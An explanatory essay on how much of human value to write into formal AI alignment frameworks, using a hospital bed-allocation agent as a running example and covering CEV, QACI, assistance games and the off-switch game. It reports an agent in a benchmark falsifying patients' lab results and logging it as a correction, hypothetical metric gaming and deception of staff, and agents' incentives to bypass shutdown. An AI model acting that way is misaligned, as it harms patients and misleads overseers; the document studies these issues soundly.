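# How Much of Human Values to Write into a Formal Framework for AI Alignment

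## What a formal alignment framework contains and where values enter it

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people want, or at least without seriously harming them. Much of this work is experimental. Researchers train a model, test it, find faults and train it again. A smaller body of work tries to develop formal alignment frameworks. Such a framework states mathematically what it means for an AI system to be safe or aligned, precisely enough that someone could prove a theorem about it or check a system against it. Whoever writes one has to decide how much of human morality to include in the mathematics.

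Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent, meaning software that can act on its own as well as answer questions, allocate its beds and budget. The managers tell it only to cut waiting times. They leave out their many other wishes because a human bed manager would already know them. A formal framework for this agent would have to specify which of those wishes count and in what form.

### The parts of a framework

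*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists three components of a formal alignment framework. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions change its surroundings. A *specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

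A policy π takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns probabilities for its next action. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modeller may not know the odds well enough to choose one distribution. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and under the definition the system qualifies as safe if the number lies in "some permissible set". For the hospital, ψ might be the probability that no patient dies within a year for lack of a bed while one is empty, and the permissible set might be every number above 0.999.

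Many frameworks have an optimiser where this one has a checker. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. *The Specification Trap* (2025) finds that the dominant approaches to alignment all represent human values in some formal object, such as a reward function or a list of principles, and then optimise the system towards it. Dalrymple and colleagues require their specifications to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy one completely and stop. This reduces optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system searches for outcomes that score highly on its objective. For example, an agent told to keep the average wait under eighteen weeks can stop searching once it meets that target, but it would keep searching if told to make the wait as short as possible.

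The scheme is still a research programme. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, the scheme is not evidence that any particular architecture is practical for deployed agents.

### Where values enter

Values enter a framework most obviously through its value specification, the part that sets out which outcomes or actions are good, bad or forbidden. Strictly, a safety specification is a value specification limited to what must not happen, or may happen only with low probability, though Dalrymple and colleagues use the term more loosely for the most important requirements of any kind.

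The mathematical form of the specification also carries values, even before anyone fills in the content. Suppose the hospital's agent earns one point for every week of waiting it saves a patient and loses 1,000 points for every death. It should then accept one death to save 1,001 weeks of waiting. Changing the weights changes the number of weeks required, but with any finite weights, enough saved weeks will outweigh a death. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a paper on planning with checked simulators, identifies this weighted sum with act consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its results. It treats side constraints, prohibitions that hold whatever the gain, as a separate kind of moral object that a framework has to represent directly.

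Values enter the world model less visibly, through the modellers' choice of what to include. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the model need not be complete, only detailed enough to express the specification. The specification therefore cannot forbid anything the modellers leave out. If the hospital's model tracks referrals, beds and money but has no variable for whether patients survive, the specification cannot include a rule about deaths.

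The same paper's appendix on harm shows another way values enter the framework. It says an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a "default utility" and some alternative event would have led to a better one. The default is part of the causal model and depends on context, so somebody has to set it. For example, a patient might wait twenty weeks because the agent gave an earlier slot to someone else. The agent harmed that patient if the default is an eighteen-week wait, but not if it is last year's average of thirty weeks.

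A checker needs a threshold, which is a judgement about acceptable risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) collects the figures that other industries use. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable annual likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. British rules for transporting dangerous substances are the most lenient, and Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels are the strictest. Two engineers could therefore agree on the world model, the specification and the proof, but disagree about whether the system passes because their thresholds differ by a factor of 100,000. Dalrymple and colleagues seem aware of this, since they want the specification to encode risk criteria that society sets, ideally by collective deliberation.

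The optimiser itself makes some moral theories easier to include than others. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, observes that a machine built to maximise reward over time will probably be easier to align with moral theories that also call for maximising something, especially act utilitarianism. Rights are harder to accommodate because they are claims that resist being weighed against other people's gains.

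### The technical question and the normative one

Gabriel's paper is also the usual reference for a distinction that runs through the whole subject. The technical question is how to encode values or principles in an artificial agent so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative question is which values or principles, if any, to encode. Stopping the hospital's agent from falsifying a record is a technical problem. Whether it should prefer a younger patient to an older one is a normative problem, and better engineering will not answer it. (Gabriel holds that the two questions bear on each other and cannot be wholly separated.)

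Gabriel argues that the normative question comes back in another form when an agent learns values from human behaviour. If the agent studies how past bed managers behaved, its builders still have to choose which managers to study. The records will also contain those managers' mistakes and prejudices along with their good sense, so they don't settle what the managers should have done.

Answers to the normative question vary in ambition. Gabriel calls an answer minimalist if the builders tie the system to some plausible scheme of human value and avoid unsafe outcomes, and maximalist if they align it with the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. Gabriel suspects that minimalism will not be enough in the end, since a system could be safe and reliable and still fall well short of what people want.

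Moral agreement would not by itself solve alignment. In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) imagines that philosophers discover the true moral theory, everyone accepts it, and engineers build it into every robot. A family sends its robot out for the weekly shopping, and it never returns because it has gone to dig wells and weave mosquito nets for the world's poorest, as the theory requires. A perfectly ethical hospital agent might likewise send the hospital's budget abroad. Baum concludes that safety, ethics, law and the user's intent are separate aims, each with its own standards.

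Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, divides the difficulty of specification differently, into three problems:

- The *normative* problem is deciding what the target should be, when values differ between people and conflict with one another.
- The *epistemic* problem is finding out what people in fact want and what an action will lead to. In Großmann's example an AI system helps a drug company to optimise a protein interaction, harmlessly as far as anyone knows, and a pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction later turns up.
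- The *dynamic* problem is that the target moves. Social norms change, and AI systems may help to change them, so that a system's own actions alter the standard by which people later judge it.

All three arise in the hospital. The managers may disagree about whom to treat first. They may agree but not know that closing a ward on Fridays raises deaths on Mondays. Or they may agree and know this in January, but find by June that patients, after dealing with the agent, have come to accept a kind of triage they would once have refused.

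*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) lists four challenges, which only partly overlap with Großmann's list. Its challenge of value change matches the dynamic problem, and its challenge of technical realisation is Gabriel's technical question. The other two split the normative problem into which values to select and who has the authority to select them. This split is useful because a hospital board could choose a rule that most patients would accept, yet have no right to choose it for them. None of the four clearly corresponds to the epistemic problem, which is a reason to keep Großmann's division.

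### A scale of specifications

How much can a specification contain? Dalrymple and colleagues set out eight levels. The wording below condenses theirs, and the hospital examples are illustrations.

| Level | The specification | For the hospital's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent has its instruction and nothing else |
| 1 | Human judges assess safety by their intuitions and preferences | A panel of doctors and patients looks over its plans |
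| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets | "Do not harm patients", as another model understands the phrase |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | Never assign two patients to one bed; never overspend |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some human concepts | Keep avoidable deaths below a set probability, where a trained network recognises "avoidable" |
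| 5 | Many parts that AI writes and humans audit, composed into a whole | Thousands of clauses on beds, drugs and records, each of which a person has checked |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties, at substantial effort | A full definition of harm to a patient |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | All of the above, and the right answer to every dispute on the wards |

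The levels are ordered by how much safety each would grant *if successfully implemented*. The ranking does not account for how likely that success is. Engineers already routinely write rules like those in Level 3 for collision avoidance in robots and for medical device software, and a failed attempt at Level 7 would not necessarily be safer than those rules.

The amount of human value in the specification also does not rise steadily with the level number. At Level 1, the judges draw on everything they care about, but none of it is written down. Levels 4 and 5 differ from their neighbours mostly in who or what produces the specification and whether a person can read it, so a Level 5 specification could be narrow or broad. The question of how much to write in bears most directly on the steps from limited properties (Level 3) to comprehensive safety (Level 6), and from there to everything people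 want (Level 7).

### What the hospital's instruction leaves out

A hospital can appear to meet a waiting-time target while its patients wait much longer than its records show. In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs examined the department's hospital in Phoenix. A sample of 226 veterans had waited an average of 115 days for a first appointment, the Associated Press (2014) reported, while the records showed 24. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting but were not on the list. According to AHRQ's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), a US health agency's summary of the investigation, the manipulation let the hospital appear to meet its quality metrics. The inspector general did not find that the delays had caused deaths, as Good, Marshall and Dooley noted in *Delays Didn't Necessarily Cause Veteran Deaths, VA Report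 Finds* (2014).

Accurate figures can also leave gaps. In England, 21.8 million cases left the waiting list in 2025/26, and 3.18 million of those were "unreported removals" rather than completed cases, according to the health minister Karin Smyth (2026) in the parliamentary answer *NHS: Waiting Lists*. These removals don't prove wrongdoing, since patients cancel and staff clear out stale entries. But Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, warn that a shorter list does not necessarily mean that the health service is meeting more need. An agent scored on the length of the list could improve its score by removing patients for any reason, without treating them.

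AI agents do take such exits. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave twelve models performance targets in 40 simulated workplaces, 19 of them in health care and drug trials. The share of runs in which a model broke an ethical, legal or safety constraint ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a trial and found only 30. It overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 patients in the database and logged the change as a data quality correction, although its instructions told it to recruit only patients who genuinely met the criteria. The experiment therefore measures how pressure from a target affects compliance with a rule stated in plain language, at roughly Level 2, but not what an agent does when the rule is missing.

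"Cut waiting times" leaves out at least four things that the managers care about, and they are not equally controversial.

A patient who dies leaves the queue just as one who recovers does. Nobody defends letting patients die to improve a statistic, so a clause against it is uncontroversial. Dividing the budget is harder, because money spent on hip operations can't go to the stroke unit. Any division implicitly puts a price on a small risk of death, and people disagree about what that price should be.

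*Deception of staff.* The agent might tell a ward that a discharge deadline exists when none does. This really does reduce waiting time, but the method is wrong. Baum separates a task's outcome from its execution to account for such cases, and gives the example of an assistant that secures a restaurant table by threatening the shift manager. Hardly anyone would object to a rule against lying to nurses, but it is hard to write formally. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a rule about what a system believes requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs, which is difficult for black-box models.

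Turning away a patient because a long operation would spoil the average is plainly wrong, but doctors routinely decide against surgery that would do more harm than good. They disagree about the cases in between. The English data count a case as completed whether the patient was treated, the patient refused treatment, or a doctor decided not to treat. An agent that sees only that a case was completed cannot tell which of these happened.

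Suppose two patients need the last intensive-care bed. Gabriel's candidate principles, which were not written with hospitals in mind, conflict in this case. Maximising total benefit favours the patient who would gain the most years of life. Giving priority to the worst-off may favour the sicker patient, who would gain less. A theory of rights may forbid moving someone already in the bed, however much another patient would gain. Given a prognosis for each patient, a programmer could write any of these rules in an afternoon, but people would still disagree about which one to write.

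The rule against deception is easy to agree on but hard to formalise, while the rule for who gets the last bed is easy to formalise but hard to agree on. Builders who include a rule for the bed take a side in a dispute that may never end. Leaving it out is not neutral either, because the agent will still fill the bed. Its only guidance is to cut waiting times, so it will tend to choose whichever patient is likely to leave soonest.

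## The case for specifying human values in full

An agent that has to assign the last intensive-care bed will follow some rule, whether or not anyone wrote one. Advocates of full specification think the same is true of everything a powerful AI system can affect. They argue that its choices will affect health, friendship, art and liberty even if its builders mentioned none of them, so the specification should cover everything people care about.

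### Complexity and fragility

Complexity of value is the claim that no short formula captures what people care about. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things worth having for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty and friendship. On this view, the list will not fit in a page of Python code because most entries need a definition that separates their worthwhile forms from their worthless ones. But according to the entry, nobody can be certain of this without first settling what moral claims mean, since the true morality might turn out to be simple. Muehlhauser and Helm support the claim with evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics, the study of how brains weigh options.

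The second claim, fragility of value, is that a strong optimiser turns a small omission into a very large loss. The case needs this claim because complexity alone would not make omissions dangerous. A city map leaves out nearly everything, and people can still use it to get home. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, gave the standard examples in *Value is Fragile* (2009). In one, a mind has almost every human value except boredom, so it finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. In another, a mind values the feelings people enjoy but not their connection to anything real, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. Yudkowsky holds that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal by itself, but he does not claim this of every value.

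An earlier essay, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), makes the point by writing human values as a sum of components, U₁ + U₂ + … + U₂₄₅. A designer who gives the machine ten commandments transfers at best rough copies of the first ten components, and the machine disregards the other 235.

How much value is lost by omitting concerns depends on how the value of each one grows with the resources it gets. Suppose the hospital's agent has 245 hours of staff time, one for each of 245 concerns, and its score covers only ten of them. It will move all the hours to those ten. If an hour on any concern is worth one point, total value stays at 245. If returns diminish, so that h hours on a concern are worth √h points, the agent's score rises from 10 to about 49.5 while total value falls from 245 to the same 49.5. If value is a product rather than a sum, a zero on any one concern makes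 the total zero, which is closest to the boredom example. Yudkowsky's sum therefore leads to disaster only with a further assumption, and theorists have since proved results about which assumptions suffice.

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay leaves out the full argument, which he says rests on about three quarters of his earlier blog posts. Its examples also concern a mind that controls the whole future. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) includes that condition in its definition of value fragility, which says that under *extreme* optimisation, even a small difference between two sets of values tends to lead to very different outcomes. The claim mostly does not apply to an agent that stops once the average wait is under eighteen weeks.

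Advocates conclude that the specification must be rich, but not all of them want people to write it by hand. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) judged that the problem has a solution, though not a simple one, and recommended that the AI learn human values in detail and then reflect on them.

### Writing a moral theory into the machine

Direct specification means writing the moral theory itself into the system. Researchers in machine ethics call this the top-down approach, as opposed to bottom-up approaches, in which a machine learns norms from experience. For example, Selmer Bringsjord and collaborators used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to state the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm differently from harm that is only foreseen.

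*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) defends the approach by arguing that what people do does not settle what they ought to do, which is close to Gabriel's point about past bed managers. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned conversation from Twitter users and was soon repeating their racism. Learning from professional ethicists instead would not remove the problem, because studies find that their intuitions are as open to bias as anyone's.

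Their alternative divides the work between logic and learning. Each rule the machine follows has the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A". The designers write three principles, on generalisation, autonomy and utility, in a formal logic. They derive a *test proposition* from a principle and a proposed rule. This is a factual statement that must be true for the rule to be ethical. They then use machine learning to judge whether it is true. The principles come entirely from the designers, and machine learning supplies only facts, including facts about what people prefer.

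The hospital agent plans to invent a discharge deadline whenever a ward is slow. To apply a generalisation principle in Kant's tradition, we check whether the plan would still work if everyone with the same reason adopted it. The plan would fail if staff then stopped believing in deadlines, and data on hospitals can help to show whether they would. This is a way to reach a rule against deception without having to determine what the agent believes.

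Principles of this kind also apply to plans nobody foresaw, so they are less vulnerable to the objection that any list will leave something out. The harder question is whether they are the right principles. Kim and colleagues explicitly do not defend their choice and refer readers to the philosophical literature. Yudkowsky thinks no designer should be trusted to choose them. Most Americans in 1800, including abolitionists, would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and people today may be making equally bad mistakes. He says that if he wrote ten inalienable rights into a machine, at least three would be wrong.

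### Coherent extrapolated volition

In indirect specification, the builders define a pointer to human values instead of writing the theory down, and leave the machine to work out what it points at. One reader of *The formal goal is a pointer* (2024), a short defence of the idea, compares this to the phrase "the contents of the box I see in front of me", which refers to something even when the speaker doesn't know what is in the box. The essay's main argument is that a sufficiently capable AI will come to understand human values anyway, as part of understanding the world. Current models already learn a good deal about them in training. The builders' job is to make the AI pursue the values it understands.

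Yudkowsky's pointer is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. It starts from the difference between a decision and a volition. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is for A, while his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for B. The procedure extends this to everyone:

1. The AI models the mind of each living person, in as much detail as the later steps need.
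2. It works out what these people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together.
3. It estimates how far to trust each result. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, *muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now.
4. It looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people that no strong disagreement counters.
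5. It acts where wishes cohere. If they are too chaotic to extrapolate, it calls a programmer or shuts down.
6. The result can rewrite or replace the whole procedure. CEV is meant as a starting point that asks what solution people want.

Yudkowsky revised the scheme as he wrote it. Later in the same essay, he demotes his rules for weighing agreement because a system that starts with compromise as a rule may never be able to vote to drop that rule.

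The programmers still make several moral choices by hand:

- *Whose values count.* The base is humans alive today. Chimpanzees get a say only if people's extrapolated wishes grant them one. Yudkowsky also chose one collective volition over a separate one for each person, partly because of infants, whose own extrapolated wishes might never lead them to become ordinary adults. His other reason is that a collective procedure could later turn itself into an individual one, but not the reverse.
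- *How to idealise them.* If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified by the wish once his hatred faded, the procedure drops it. Somebody had to decide that the calmer Fred is the one to consult, and how many years of imagined growth to allow.
- *How to merge conflicts.* A strong preference held by 10% of people can counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky refuses to add a bill of rights, and accepts that 80% of humanity might therefore vote to disenfranchise the other 20%.
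- *When to reject the answer.* A "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no. If the answer is no, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries in all, which gives them log₂ 3, or roughly 1.6 bits, of influence over the future.

He acknowledges that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, question the first choice on the list. They point out that the population includes sociopaths and sadists, and they find it far from obvious that AI should be aligned with human preferences at all.

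### The question-answer counterfactual interval

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) is a pointer to one person at a desk. Orthogonal, the research organisation behind it, described QACI as its best candidate for a formal goal.

The AI first sends a large file of random data, the "question", to a person's computer. The person spends a day on it and sends back a file, the "answer". The exchange serves to mark a stretch of history with a known input and output, whatever the files contain, so that a formula can express what the person would have answered to a different question.

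To ask that, the formula has to find the question file inside a mathematical description of the universe. Leake and Persson do this in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* with pairs of programs. One program splits a state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other puts a new file of the same length in its place. Simpler and faster pairs get more weight. The formula then swaps in a question such as "return a good scoring of actions", follows the altered world forward and finds the reply. It reads the reply as mathematics, and a valid reply is a function u that gives every action available to the AI a score between 0 and 1. The person doesn't have to solve ethics in a day, because they can use the reply to request another interval and pass their notes on to it.

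Different hypotheses about the world yield different functions. In the simplest version the formula averages them, with w(u) as the weight of the hypotheses that lead to u:

Score(a) = Σ w(u) · u(a)

The AI then looks for an action with a high score. No computer could calculate the score exactly, but Leake argues in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* that an AI can make reasonable guesses about it, as people guess a friend's thoughts without simulating the history of the universe.

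QACI still requires moral choices, but at different points from CEV. Someone must choose the person at the desk, the length of the intervals, the person's tools and the wording of the first question. The last three choices do the idealising that CEV does through imagined growth. The formula has no rule for conflicts between people, so the person at the desk must settle them. It does need a rule for conflicts between scoring functions, which Leake and Persson leave open. Suppose one function, with weight 0.75, scores three actions 1, 0 and 0.7, and another, with weight 0.25, scores them 0, 1 and 0.7. Averaging picks the first action, with 0.75 against 0.7 for the third. A rule that required a score above zero from both functions would pick the third. Leake and Persson consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule because it might make threats between the functions harder.

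The choice of whose values the AI extrapolates matters most if people's values would differ even after long reflection. A critic of *The formal goal is a pointer* asked whether Mao Zedong had the right values and merely made mistakes. The essay's author was 60% confident that nearly everyone would converge on the same values if they were rational enough, which is low confidence for such an important assumption. The author conceded that if people wouldn't converge, the only sure remedy is to be the person whose values the AI extrapolates.

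### Why the merging rule matters

Rules for merging people's values can look fair and still give one person control. A natural method is to rescale everyone's utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome, to the same variance and add them up. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* tests this method on Bob, who assigns the highest number to one outcome and the lowest to all the others.

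With N possible outcomes, Bob's marks have a standard deviation of about 1/√N, so rescaling increases the gap between his favourite and the rest to about √N. Someone who likes half the outcomes and dislikes the other half ends up with a gap of 2. If eight billion such people all dislike Bob's favourite, together they can count 16 billion points against it. Bob outvotes them once N exceeds about 2.6 × 10²⁰. An AI choosing among possible designs for its successor has far more options than that.

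Majority rule fails differently, since a united 51% could have the AI torment the other 49% to satisfy a mild preference. A later version of CEV tries to prevent this by having a delegate for each person negotiate as if a lottery among the votes would decide the outcome. This gives an advantage to anyone who wants others to suffer, because the other delegates will make concessions to keep that wish out of the lottery. Such a person can extract larger concessions if the harm they want is worse.

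In these examples, the AI knows perfectly what each person wants. They show problems with particular rules for combining people's values, and some better rule may exist. But they also show that a specification could describe every individual's values correctly and still lead to disaster because of one line about how to add them up.

### What behaviour leaves open

Finding out what each person wants is itself a problem. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour is not enough. They describe a person as a reward function R, which scores actions, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only π, and every reward function is compatible with it, because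 one possible planner ignores R and outputs π.

Consider three bed managers who always give the last bed to the sicker of two patients.

| Manager | Reward if the sicker patient gets the bed | Reward if the healthier one does | Planner | An AI serving this manager's reward would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | −1 | Picks the highest reward | The sicker patient |
| Anti-rational | −1 | +1 | Picks the lowest reward | The healthier patient |
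| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks the sicker patient whatever the reward | Either |

If the manager is rational and the AI assumes the opposite, the AI loses two points on every bed, the most it could lose. Watching more decisions will not help, because the action with the highest original score always has the lowest reversed score, so both assumptions fit the same decisions.

Simplicity, which scientists usually use to choose between theories that fit equally well, doesn't help the observer here. The anti-rational account is nearly as simple as the rational one, since it only adds two minus signs, and Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the indifferent account is among the simplest. They conclude that the builders must add *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they reason that no observation can supply.

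Critics reply that the same argument would count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics, where it still seems a good guide. A physicist could "explain" the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that ever happens. Critics add that the true account of a person could be very complicated and still be the simplest one that generates the behaviour. This reply weakens the claim that perverse accounts are simpler than the true one, but it is less effective against the anti-rational manager, who only has to be about as simple as the rational one.

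A more practical reply is that people read one another's wishes correctly every day. Mindermann and Armstrong agree, and infer that people must share the normative assumptions they use. Developers could borrow these assumptions, but would have to build them into the machine. Predicting people successfully does not show that the assumptions are right, since all three managers are equally predictable. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that an observer can attribute preferences to someone either to predict what they will do or to satisfy those preferences, and that the best attribution for one purpose may be a poor one for the other.

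CEV and QACI both use more than recorded behaviour, but they still need such assumptions. CEV may use a full readout of Fred's brain, but it then needs a rule that his hatred of Steve is a fault and not one of his values. QACI assumes that a person's considered written answer is the authority on what is good. Both assumptions are plausible, and they are part of the specification.

### Whether to settle the target now

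Even people who accept all this disagree about when to work on it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that arguing about what a friendly AI should want is "easy, fun, and distracting", since without a technical solution the designer's wishes have no effect on the outcome. He announced a fee of $10 for 48 hours, or $1,000 for a permanent pass, for speculating on his mailing list about what CEV would produce. Nate Soares, then his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar argument in *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*. He thinks most of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than choosing what to point it at.

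*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues for analyzing alignment targets now. If engineers learn to aim an AI, they may aim it successfully at a target with a hidden flaw, and there may be little time to look for flaws then, even if somebody has shut down every competing project. The analysis can also be useful without producing a good target, because each bad target it rules out is one fewer that somebody might build. The negotiating version of CEV, for example, has a flaw that Yudkowsky described on Arbital's CEV page in 2023, nineteen years after the original essay.

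The two sides disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky also wrote that a project can fail as easily on the last step as on the first, and he was objecting to speculation, explicitly exempting anyone who points out a problem. The two sides differ mainly over how much time will pass between learning to aim an AI and having to choose a target. Anyone who expects years can reasonably put off choosing. Leake's plan leaves no such gap, because the AI acts only once, and that action almost certainly builds and launches a more powerful successor.

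## The case for leaving values to the people the system serves

CEV and QACI are both meant to direct a machine toward the right values. Under a more modest proposal, the machine only has to try to do what its principal wants. The principal is the person or group it acts for, such as the hospital's managers. The framework then does not specify what is worth wanting.

### Intent alignment

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed this definition in 2018 and calls the property *intent alignment*. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP in 2021, he described an aligned system as one "trying to do what we want it to do".

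The definition covers only the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. If the hospital's agent cancels the Friday clinics because it wrongly believes the managers would approve, it is still aligned in Christiano's sense, though better information would have prevented the mistake. Similarly, an assistant can be devoted to an employer and still buy apples when the employer prefers oranges.

Christiano wanted a term for the problem of getting a machine to try to do the right thing, separate from problems such as understanding what humans want. He expected these two problems to need totally different techniques. A machine that is trying to help will also do some of the remaining work itself, such as asking whether its employer prefers apples or oranges when the answer is worth the interruption. Christiano at first said that the problems he left out were less urgent, but he later agreed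 that a definition is a bad way to rank research priorities.

Another argument for the definition, a political one, is that developers who follow it do not impose their own values. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, calls intent alignment value-neutral because it concerns only how far an agent obeys its principal. The article contrasts this with Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943 and refused to draw white couples while drawing couples of other races. Many people concluded that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. Christiano, whom Stephen Casper quotes, worries that if companies present extremely cautious and inoffensive systems as successes of alignment, people who find those systems frustrating may turn against alignment as a whole.

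### Assistance games

Christiano admits that his definition is extremely imprecise, and that "what the principal wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying". An *assistance game* is one way to make it precise. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea under the name CIRL. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. A robot that adopted this reward function as its own would watch its owner drink coffee in the morning and learn to want coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's one permanent goal is to maximise the human's reward, and it has to find out what that reward is.

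The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how actions change the state. It also has a set Θ of possible preferences and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and the human's actual preference θ. The game starts with a randomly chosen state and θ. Only the human sees θ, but both players know how likely each θ was. In every round, both players observe the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward.

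In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person with θ = 0.52 slightly prefers paperclips, so two paperclips are worth 1.04 to them, while one item of each kind is worth 1. But if they make two paperclips, the robot will infer a strong preference and make 90 more, for a total of 0.52 × 92, or about 47.8. If they make one of each and the robot correctly infers that their preference is weak, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The person therefore gains by giving up a little now to teach the robot. This teaching follows from the shared reward, even though it isn't written into the rules.

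The designers still choose Θ, though not θ, and their choice limits what the robot can learn. In the example, no θ represents a person who wants fewer office supplies. Similarly, if the hospital's Θ covers only trade-offs between waiting times and cost, the agent will never learn from the managers that deaths matter.

Solving these games is hard, but researchers have made progress. *AssistanceZero* (2025) introduces a training method that produced better assistants than other approaches did, both in simulation and with real people. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods that let a human and an assistant learn, over many rounds, to get about 63% of the reward that the best joint strategy would have gotten. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

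### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from turning it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed that the machine's uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason.

Suppose the hospital's agent has a plan to turn a ward into a day clinic but is uncertain how the manager weighs faster treatment against the loss of beds. It assigns probability 0.6 to the plan being worth +10 to her and 0.4 to it being worth −20. The agent can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch, or switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the manager either allow it or switch the agent off.

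| The agent's choice | If the plan is good (0.6) | If the plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfectly informed manager | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the manager stops the plan only when it is bad, so the agent keeps any possible gain and avoids any possible loss.

This works even if the agent has only slight doubts about the plan. If it were 90% sure the plan was good, acting would be worth 7 and deferring 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. This result appeals to people who want to leave values out of the framework, because it makes the agent's ignorance of human values a reason to accept correction.

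### When the human errs or knows less

The manager in the table never makes mistakes. Suppose instead that she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e. If she is wrong one time in five, deferring is worth 3.2 and the agent still defers. If she is wrong more than about 43% of the time, the agent does better by switching itself off.

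A more confident agent tolerates fewer mistakes. If it is 90% sure of the plan, it prefers to act alone once she errs more than about 18% of the time. If it is certain, any chance of error is enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for the incentive to defer, which applies when the agent's belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

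Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the plan rises with its value, and C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The agent defers when Δ is positive, so uncertainty favours deferring, while a strong opinion about the plan counts against it. Sometimes the agent should not defer, and the paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Designers also can't just make the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent with no idea what people want cannot choose useful plans.

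In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied machines that learn what a person wants from the person's choices. In each of 1,000 simulations, a machine received 30 noisy comparisons and had to decide whether to act, do nothing or defer. Machines that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes deferred, but a machine that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never did. Consulting people also takes up their time. In the hospital example, the agent that is 90% sure gains only 2 by deferring, so it will act alone if asking would take up manager time worth more than 2.

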